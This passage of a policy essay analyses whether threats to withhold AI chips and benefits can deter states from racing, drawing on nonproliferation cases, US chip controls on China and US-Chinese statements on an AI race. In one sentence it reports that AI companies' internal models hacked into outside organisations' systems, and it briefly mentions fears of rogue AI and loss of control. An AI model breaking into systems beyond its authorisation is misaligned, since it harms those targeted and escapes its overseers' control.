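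North Korea's government has said publicly what it learned from Libya. In March 2011, during the bombing of Libya, its foreign ministry described the country's disarmament deal as a trick to disarm it before invading. After a nuclear test in 2016, state media cited the fates of Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein. When an adviser to President Trump held up Libya as a model in 2018, a North Korean vice-minister objected that Libya's nuclear program had only been at an early stage, whereas North Korea already had nuclear weapons.

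These statements are useful to a government that wants to justify its arsenal. North Korea had tested twice before Gaddafi fell, so his death cannot explain why it built a bomb, though it may help explain why it will not give the bomb up. It is also unclear whether keeping the programme would have saved Gaddafi, since Libya might well have had no usable weapon by 2011. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm can see that Gaddafi complied and that the countries he had bargained with later helped to overthrow him. NATO intervened to protect civilians from his army, which would do little to reassure such a ruler.

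Iran's experience came closest to testing the promise itself. After the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, while European governments tried and largely failed to keep trade going. From mid-2019 it exceeded them in stages, and in 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, not far from the roughly 90% used in weapons. It had more than 400 kilograms of this material by June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites. The two countries began a larger war against Iran in February 2026.

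KEI's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* (2026) concludes that the war exposed the failure of nuclear latency, the strategy of being able to build a nuclear weapon without actually building one. That ability can alarm an enemy without deterring it. The same events can also be read as a warning against enriching so much uranium. Iran might have been safer if it had kept to the 2015 nuclear deal's 3.67% enrichment limit, but after the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran's leaders would have had to trust the same government to keep them safe.

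Iran is the clearest evidence that a bargain can fail because a state doubts the other side will keep its promise, rather than because the benefits are too small. The economic relief was enough for Iran to accept strict limits, and Iran kept to them for a year after losing much of what it had gained. North Korea's case fits both explanations, because the benefits were modest and late, and it cheated while still receiving them. The benefits were enough for Libya, perhaps because Gaddafi was giving up little and believed that his relations with the West had changed.

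Offering larger benefits also does little to overcome this kind of doubt. In the earlier worked example, complying was worth 100, the benefits at stake came to 16, and a frightened ruler counted defeat as −1,000. If such a ruler thinks that compliance raises the chance of an overthrow by 1.5 percentage points, the expected loss cancels the 16. Doubling the benefits would raise that threshold to only about 3 points.

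### When a loss restrains and when it provokes

| State | What it could lose | Alternative to defiance, as it saw it | Stage when pressure became serious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Reactor fuel, arms, protection | Weaker but continuing American support | Research | Stopped after 15 years |
| Pakistan | Aid | Facing India without a bomb | Most enrichment technology in hand | Went on |
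| Japan | Oil | Leaving China and Indochina | Already at war | Attacked |
| Libya | Relief from sanctions | Normal relations with the West | Early | Stopped |
| North Korea | Fuel oil, reactors | Relying on American promises | Plutonium frozen, secret enrichment | Built a bomb |
| Iran | Oil income | Relying on American promises | Could enrich uranium | Complied, then expanded after 2018 |

Dependence explains part of this pattern. Taiwan's dependence gave the United States influence that it never had over Pakistan. But Japan was among the most dependent of the six, and its dependence gave it a reason to seize its own supply. Taiwan had no supply it could seize, and it could get its benefits back by stopping work that was still in the laboratory, whereas Japan would have had to give up an empire. Dependence therefore seems to restrain a state that has an acceptable way to keep the benefit,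 and may push others to escape their dependence by force.

The stage of the programme mattered too. Taiwan and Libya stopped while they still had little, so they gave up less by complying, and cheating would have taken years to produce a weapon. By 1979 Pakistan had already obtained the technology that foreign suppliers could have refused it. North Korea held spent fuel and could extract plutonium from it within months of the inspectors leaving. Revoking benefits after a state has the main ingredients takes away income but leaves the programme largely intact.

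In most of these cases, what the state would face without the weapon counted at least as much as the benefits on offer. Pakistan's rulers weighed aid against the prospect of facing India alone, and Iran's had to weigh sanctions relief against the risk that disarming would invite an attack. Neither comparison depends much on the size of the offer. Miller recommends in the CNAS commentary that Washington put nonproliferation ahead of its other disputes with a state, and sometimes lift sanctions unrelated to the nuclear programme. That would make the offer larger and might make it more believable, but a later president could still go back on it.

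Six states in four histories are too few to show how often such threats succeed. The selection effect applies here too, since governments that the likely loss deterred from the start have left few records. We also cannot know what would have happened in 1941 if the oil had kept flowing, or in 1979 without the invasion of Afghanistan. Most of the documents on Taiwan and Pakistan are American, so we have to rely partly on inference for the motives of those two governments. The histories show some of the ways a threat can fail, but are less useful for judging which is most common.

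A closing window is the failure that should worry an AI provider most, because decisive advantage may go to whoever acts first. A fixed stock of chips loses value quickly in a race, even though chips are not used up as fuel oil is. If a rival's compute doubles every six months, as Gan's model assumes, a state that starts level and can buy no more chips will have a quarter of the rival's compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. If that state thinks it might win the race at all, its best chance is on the day of the cut-off.

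The danger is greatest with a state that has a large stockpile of chips and is close behind the leader, because a state that rents its computing abroad has nothing left to race with after a cut-off. Even a state with a large stockpile may wait if it expects to make good chips itself within a few years, since its position would then improve with time.

The terms for restoring supply matter as they did in 1941. A provider that asks only for a return to the agreed limits, and can show that it will then resume deliveries, gives the state a better option than a dash. If the provider adds demands about territory, trade or the form of government, the penalty for cheating may become a reason to race. Even modest terms will not help if the state thinks the provider means to win the race during the pause.

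## Chip controls on China as a test

No government has yet cut off AI benefits because a state broke a promise of restraint. The closest case is the American effort to limit China's supply of AI chips, which began in October 2022. It is a poor test of deterrence, but it offers the most evidence of how much a close rival wants foreign chips and how firmly a provider will withhold them.

### From a ban to a 25% share

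In 2022 the United States barred Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips, from selling its best processors to China. The Biden administration then tried to hold China at a fixed level of performance while American chips kept improving. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls this a "freeze-in-place" strategy. When Washington tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within them. The H20 has about a seventh of the raw computing power of Nvidia's H200 but plenty of fast memory, so it is poor at training large models and good at inference, which is running models that are already trained.

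On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. Washington raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% the same day, and China had just added seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, to its export control list. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia 2025). It also expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, or 15% of what it would otherwise have sold.

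The ban lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that the White House had assured it of licences. The administration then said it expected 15% of the H20 revenue, but it had not put this into a regulation by late August (Gordon 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). By then Chinese officials were pressing companies, particularly those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia chips.

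On 8 December 2025, Trump made a bigger offer, under which Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The government collects its share as an import duty, which Trump proclaimed on 14 January 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, but the licence terms require a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China, so they enter the country first. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes both the duty and the testing requirement. A direct charge on the exports would have been legally risky, because the US Constitution forbids export taxes.

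By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Few chips were delivered, because Beijing insisted on approving each purchase separately. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, out of American allowances of up to 100,000 apiece, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

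On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

BIS had filed its rule on third-country chips and rented compute the day before. Under the rule, any data centre in the world needs a licence to rent Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules. About 760 H200s reach that limit, while the largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Morrison Foerster points out that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work among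 them. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### The effect on Chinese developers

Chinese companies have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that they owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* gives a much higher figure of 15%. Such estimates depend heavily on which chips the researchers count and whether they assign them by owner or by location.

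Chinese companies' models are less far behind than their hardware. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American frontier. He blames a shortage of compute, which he attributes partly to the controls and partly to a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies would therefore probably have had far fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

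The gap in models is fairly small partly because Chinese developers adapted. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party finds that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on models that need less compute, copied capabilities from American models, and trained on restricted Nvidia chips. It concludes that China could not field a competitive AI industry without Western supplies of some kind. The committee favours strict controls, so it has some reason to stress this dependence, but independent estimates also suggest that China still relies heavily on foreign chips.

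Smuggled chips are the hardest part of China's supply to measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China. Customs records suggest that one smuggling route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

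Chinese firms also rent compute abroad. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The estimate predates the new rule, which targets this supply. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models. Alibaba said it could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Both companies spoke within three days of the filing, so they were predicting losses they had not yet suffered.

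The effect of losing a third of Chinese compute depends on how fast that compute is growing. If it doubles every six months, the rate in Gan's model, the loss sets developers back by about three and a half months. If it doubles once a year, the delay is seven months. The delay would be longer if the rule also slowed later growth, and shorter if some of the rented compute moved to places where BIS could not find it.

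| Source of compute | Estimated size | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed Nvidia chips | About 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong | Washington, Nvidia or Beijing |
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Nobody, after delivery |
| Chips rented abroad | Perhaps a third of China's compute by the end of 2027 | Washington and the data centres' owners |
| Huawei's chips | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Washington and its allies, in part, through memory and equipment |

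Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output is held back by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, it would make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia until 2028. Memory should become less scarce by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's throughout that time.

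Outsiders find Huawei's output hard to estimate because the company secretly obtained chip parts from TSMC through two obscure Chinese design firms. Rhodium Group notes that US government sources expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while others projected 700,000 or more.

Controls also take time to work because buyers stock up before the controls begin. DeepSeek trained the model that startled American investors in January 2025 on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. The controls will therefore probably have a larger effect than the present gap between American and Chinese models suggests.

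### Leverage now and self-sufficiency later

Supporters of the controls think they slow China down and give Washington something to trade. The figures on Huawei support the first claim. The best evidence for the second is the resumption of H20 sales to China, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of a bargain for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Shortly before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. Rhodium Group reads the episode as partly an admission that China's pressure worked, so it is unclear which government was using leverage on the other.

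Critics, most prominently Huang, argue that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Rhodium Group agrees that the 2022 controls strongly boosted China's drive for self-reliance, though the Chinese government had been investing heavily in its chip industry since at least 2014. Huang told investors in 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to zero. That drop doesn't show that Chinese chips caught up, because Washington banned the best American chips and Beijing refused many of the rest, and either would have reduced Nvidia's share.

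The Trump administration tried to answer this criticism by selling China chips only slightly better than Chinese ones. Lutnick wanted to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". Rhodium Group calls this approach a sliding scale and identifies a flaw in it. If Washington relaxes the limits whenever Huawei improves, China gets both better Chinese chips and better American ones by supporting Huawei. Such a policy rewards China for becoming less dependent on American chips.

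Which reading is right depends mostly on when transformative AI arrives. If Epoch AI's forecast is roughly correct, China will remain short of good chips until at least 2030, so the controls would still hurt it in a race that ends by then. In a longer race, domestic supply would gradually replace what Washington withholds. But Washington has already largely lost the ability to deter China by threatening to withhold chips, because it imposed the controls before seeking a bargain. It can still offer to lift them, though that offer has lost value since Beijing began turning chips away.

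### Why this is a poor test of deterrence

A threat to revoke benefits can deter only if the recipient knows what would trigger it. Washington never promised China chips in return for restraint. China could not have kept the H20 on sale in April 2025 by limiting the size of its training runs, and no Chinese laboratory broke a commitment by training a better model. The conditions on the H200 were also unrelated to restraint. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a seller had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory had tested the chips.

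The terms also changed too often for anyone to rely on them. Between April 2025 and November 2026 Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, asked for a share of the revenue, offered a much stronger chip at a higher price, and restricted the renting of chips abroad. A Chinese official trying to keep the supply open could reasonably have concluded that rare earths mattered more to Washington than anything Chinese AI companies did.

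The people who wrote the main rules, at least, always meant them to slow China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to prevent Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models that could support weapons development, espionage or cyberattacks. This is a policy of denial, which can succeed completely without changing any Chinese leader's mind, so China's continued development of frontier models is not evidence that threats to revoke AI benefits fail to deter. A slower Chinese programme would not be evidence that such threats work, because it might reflect a shortage of chips instead of a decision to hold back.

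Rhodium Group separates controls that Washington means to keep, such as those on chipmaking equipment, from controls that it imposes in order to trade away. Its main difficulty with the H20 ban is deciding which kind it was, since officials began claiming that it had always been a bargaining chip only when they lifted it. This confusion weakens deterrence because a state cannot earn relief from a control that the provider intends to keep, and it may see little reason to make concessions over one that the provider is about to drop anyway.

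### What a close rival will accept

Chinese companies badly want American chips. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $0.9 million) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not license for China, cost over 20 million yuan. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

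The Chinese government values the same chips differently. Officials told companies that they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. The government might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance to stay in Hong Kong, which, according to Tom's Hardware, cannot supply enough electricity to run the chips.

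This preference matters for any bargain that relies on the threat of a chip cut-off. Training is a finite job that leaves a model behind, so China keeps the main result even if the supply of chips then stops. Inference needs more chips every year as people use AI more, and a cut-off there would hurt hospitals, factories and government offices. Beijing therefore seems willing to import chips for training, which an AI agreement would restrict, while avoiding the continuing dependence on imports for inference that would make the threat effective.

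Refusing the chips may also have set China back less than the queue in Hong Kong suggests. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the 600,000 chips would add about 30% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies China had at the end of 2025. If compute doubles every six months, that is a little over two months of growth. A government could reasonably accept a two-month delay to protect its own chipmakers' market.

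Beijing also had a security argument. American officials and legislators had discussed adding kill switches or tracking to Nvidia's chips to prevent smuggling, and Chinese authorities asked whether the H20 contained any such feature. Nvidia said it did not. Better hardware controls, such as the ability to switch off a chip remotely, would make it easier to carry out a threat to withdraw the benefit from China, but they would probably also make Beijing less willing to buy the chips.

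The refusal could have been partly a bargaining tactic. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 in August 2025, and four months later Trump offered the H200, which is more than six times as powerful. He had also said that he might allow a version of Blackwell. These improving offers gave Beijing some reason to wait. If it was bargaining, China might accept dependence on better terms, though the limits on inference chips suggest it more likely wanted to replace foreign chips with domestic equivalents. Even then, Beijing judged the loss of the H200 small enough to risk.

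In China, companies would bear most of the loss from revocation, but the government would decide whether to race. A provider that judged its leverage from black-market prices would therefore overestimate it considerably.

### What revocation costs the provider

Nvidia's lobbying is the clearest example of commercial pressure against revocation. In August 2025, Huang described China as a $50 billion opportunity for that year, and he spent months arguing that American companies should be free to sell there. The H20 ban ended four days after he met with Trump. AsiaOne reported that the decision to ease the H200 rules followed months of lobbying by Huang and a summit between Trump and Xi.

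Charging for licences gives the government its own reason to keep allowing sales. A 25% duty on $2.4 billion of sales would raise $600 million in three months, if it applies to their full value. This is little money for the US Treasury, but officials who defend the arrangement as a source of income would find it awkward to stop the sales. Bessent was already presenting the 15% share as a model for other companies in 2025.

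However, losing the Chinese market did Nvidia little visible harm. In the quarter after the H20 ban, it shipped none of those chips to Chinese customers, yet its revenue rose 56% from a year earlier to $46.7 billion. Other buyers wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. A provider loses little revenue by revoking access when demand exceeds supply, but it would lose more if the AI boom slowed and it needed customers. A threat that looks credible during a chip shortage may therefore be less credible a few years later.

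The halt of November 2026 is harder to interpret. It came days after Huang resigned over reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia may have wanted to avoid trouble in Washington, or it may have seen no point in adding to 600,000 chips that China would not let in. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

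Whatever the reason, no government ordered Nvidia to stop selling chips it was licensed to sell. As in the Fable 5 episode, a recipient that had kept its promises would still have lost its supply. A provider government that relies on private companies to keep its side of a bargain would need some way to make them deliver, such as a purchase guarantee or a legal duty to supply.

American policy also came from several offices with different aims. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that BIS described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Even this strict rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, on the grounds that they pose less of a threat. That exemption and the one for US-headquartered buyers reduce the cost to American sellers,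 which makes the rule easier to keep in place.

### China's own threats

China can also withhold goods that other countries need. After BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips could violate American export rules, China restricted licences for rare earths and magnets, and factories in several countries faced shutdowns. Rhodium Group attributes part of the change in policy on the H20 to this pressure and to antitrust investigations of American companies. China had been investigating Nvidia since 2024 over its purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

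Such retaliation makes a provider less likely to follow through. If fear of losing magnets for its car and weapons factories cut the chance of follow-through from 50% to 20% in the first section's example, the expected loss would fall from 25 to 10. Washington can offset this by stockpiling rare earths and finding other suppliers before it makes a threat. This takes years, as does China's effort to replace Nvidia.

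China has also begun to prepare export controls on its own AI. In October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover companies that install restricted models abroad but not foreigners who use them through a website or app. Technology that developers have already published would stay exempt. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

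The draft makes Chinese AI a little less dependable for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems. A government that adopted Chinese models to avoid an American cut-off could now face a Chinese one, at least for unpublished models. That might slightly strengthen the American threat against smaller states, but it gives Washington no additional leverage over China.

### How dependent states responded

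The United Arab Emirates responded differently to American pressure. Its leading AI company, G42, used equipment from Huawei and had invested in Chinese technology companies. G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser. In October 2023 Washington began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the UAE and many of its neighbours. Two months later G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the company would phase out its Chinese hardware because it could not work closely with both sides. G42's investment fund sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards.

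Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In May 2025 Nvidia announced Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, with G42, OpenAI and Oracle among its partners. American officials did not approve the first large quantity of chips for G42 itself, up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced, until November 2025, nearly two years after the company had agreed to change suppliers.

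This bargain was easier to reach than one with China would be. The UAE could not design or make comparable chips, and the US demand was specific. Inspectors can check whether a data centre contains Huawei equipment more easily than they can find out what a model is for. G42 also gave up little, since it exchanged one foreign supplier for a better one. It did not have to restrain its AI development, and the deal left it with far more compute. The case is good evidence that a dependent state will change its suppliers to keep access to American technology, but only weak evidence that it would give up frontier AI.

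The November rule makes a more openly conditional threat to the countries through which chips reach China. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the American export system. Malaysia and Singapore have much to lose, and trade records like those that exposed the Malaysian discrepancy give BIS some means of detecting a breach. Their response over the next year should be a better test of revocation than anything Washington has done to China.

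The bargain with G42 has also started to change Washington's incentives. Once OpenAI and Oracle depend on machines in Abu Dhabi, a cut-off would disrupt American companies along with Emirati ones, and both would have reason to lobby against it. Washington can still block new chip shipments with little disruption to the chips already running, so its threat of a cut-off is probably strongest while the data centre is growing.

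## What leaders say, and whether they are right

Whether losing foreign chips and models would deter a government depends heavily on what it expects the winner of the race to gain. American and Chinese leaders have made many public statements bearing on this, but most also serve another purpose, such as winning votes, budgets or contracts.

### Washington wants to win

The clearest official call for a race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to Rendall and colleagues. Congress can ignore the commission's advice, so the recommendation shows what some advisers believed but little about policy. The Trump administration took up the theme in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which had "Winning the Race" in its title.

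On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Asked about this the next day, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said the government could put guardrails in place, but did not say which. A day later he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

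It is unclear what Trump thinks a country would gain by winning the AI race. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu 2026) lists what attracts him to AI, including a contest that America is currently winning, huge construction projects, a booming stock market and technology bosses who compete for his attention. None of these requires superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also point to the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a racing state. A president who expected the first country to reach AGI to rule the others would be unlikely to allow sales of good chips to America's main rival in return for a quarter of the revenue.

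In the deterrence condition, Trump's public position implies a high value on winning (W) and almost no weight on catastrophe (x), both of which favour racing. Few countries could punish the United States by withholding AI benefits anyway. His beliefs matter more for the promises Washington makes to others, because a government that wants to win will struggle to convince a rival that holding back is safe.

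Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason for not stopping, saying on 8 September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from a liberal think tank that wants talks on slowing AI, suggests that Chinese cooperation might therefore change Washington's mind, but also allows for the gloomier possibility that nothing would. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but described losing the lead to China as a threat to national security.

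AI companies have made the most detailed case for staying ahead. In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. It urges Washington to tighten chip controls and to stop Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic thinks these measures could give American models a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese ones in 2028.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line where one side wins for good. It expects a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI and who gains militarily. But in the scenario it prefers, the American lead keeps growing, and a lead that grows for long enough is much the same as a decisive one. Anthropic also says such a lead would give Washington leverage to make Beijing cooperate. A Chinese official reading this would have reason to doubt an American offer of benefits in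 return for restraint, because the United States would be asking China to hold back while planning to extend its own lead.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to constrain, so its paper partly serves its own commercial interest. The paper also shows how quickly a company's emphasis can change. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked into outside organisations' systems. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development. By September, Anthropic was saying that the world would benefit from a verifiable mechanism for slowing down together. The company could want both a lead and a coordinated slowdown without contradiction, but four months earlier it had placed nearly all its emphasis on the lead.

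### Beijing wants to catch up and keep control

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China lacked some of the basic theory and core technologies of AI. He called on the party to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative". *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), a written statement to a US Senate subcommittee by Anthropic's head of national security, quotes these words. Chhabra chose passages that supported the case for stricter chip controls. Xi's words fit a plan to beat America to superintelligence, but they equally fit a wish for China's factories to run on Chinese chips and software.

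China's industrial plans mostly concern the use of AI. Its AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and the state, and officials give high priority to "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Chhabra agrees that China is expressly focused on adoption. Beijing has also put tens of billions of dollars into chips and AI, and the armed forces are buying commercial models, some of them to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. China added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. That power could supply ordinary users of AI or a crash programme to train one very large model.

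Several researchers doubt that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to three things they would not expect in an actual race: governments invest relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries, and developers publish many frontier models openly.

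These sources are less independent than they look, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the paper with Rendall, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh. Some of the evidence is also dated. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private, and the export controls Beijing drafted in October 2026 cover some AI models. But the evidence that China is racing comes largely from American companies and officials with a stake in the answer.

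Beijing's choices may be more informative than either camp's claims. It left 600,000 good Nvidia chips in Hong Kong to protect its domestic chipmakers, which it probably would not have done if it expected a decisive advantage by 2028. It might still have left them there if it expected to get what it needed by renting compute or copying American models. Even so, the decision fits a government planning for ten years of industrial growth better than one that is racing.

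If China mainly wants to put AI to wide use, it has much less to gain from racing, so the threat of losing AI benefits has less temptation to outweigh. But the threat is also weaker, because Chinese models can already do many of the jobs a factory or office would want an American model for. Since China would not be planning to race anyway, the threat would mainly serve to keep Beijing from changing its mind.

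Chinese leaders also talk often about control. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, Xi said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he repeated the theme at the White House in September. The Center for American Progress thinks this concern comes from the Communist Party's interest in its own survival, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The think tank also thinks Beijing probably believes it can manage its own laboratories and worries more that an American company will release a dangerous model under commercial pressure.

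This is an inference by American analysts, who note that Chinese writers use several definitions of "loss of control". If it is right, the benefit Beijing would value most is American restraint. No export licence could replace that, and Washington could withdraw it only by restarting the danger for everyone. The party would also have a reason to talk that has nothing to do with its own plans, since a state can sincerely promise to keep its AI under human control while building it as fast as possible.

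### Two summits in the autumn of 2026

Before Xi arrived in Washington in September, each government saw the other as the obstacle to a common safety strategy, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). In a post that many observers took as a signal of Beijing's terms, the state broadcaster CCTV asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and asked Washington to show that any rules would bind American companies first. These demands are reasonable from the country that is behind, but they could also be a way to delay talks indefinitely, because the two governments might never agree on what counts as a genuine threat.

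Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the day of the summit Trump said superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The two leaders did set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that they had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in official statements since then the term may mean only AI.

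Trump's tone on AI regulation kept shifting. In early November he signalled that he was open to guardrails (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he warned against robust regulation that would "stifle" the industry (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). At that month's meetings in Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

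None of these commitments limits how capable a model either country may build, or how soon. The channel might still help a later agreement, because a government that suspects a breakout could at least ask about it.

### How a lead could become decisive

The main argument that AI could give a state a decisive advantage is that AI can speed up AI research. Programming agents already do a large share of the engineering in AI laboratories. Better systems could find better training methods, design better chips and help manufacture them, and each gain would make the next one easier. Researchers call a very fast version of this process an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody coordinates a slowdown.

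Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI begins to do research ten times as fast as before. By the time the laggard reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made progress that would once have taken five years. With the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, the gap would be 10 to 20 years of progress at the old pace.

In this simple version, the gap stops growing once the laggard speeds up too, and the laggard is again only six months behind in calendar time. The leader's best opportunity comes before then. The gap would keep widening if each advance made the leader even faster, or if the leader also had many more chips. Anthropic expects the second effect, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and discover better algorithms.

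A leader would still have to deal with a rival's nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues list ways writers think AI might help. It might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers so that the leader could destroy them all in one strike, create a missile defence that almost nothing gets through, or break into the systems a government uses to command its nuclear forces.

### Reasons to doubt it

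In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon considers these possibilities and finds each unlikely. An attack on the command systems would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. If AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships that hunt them. A government can also cut its nuclear systems off from outside networks much more thoroughly than it does now.

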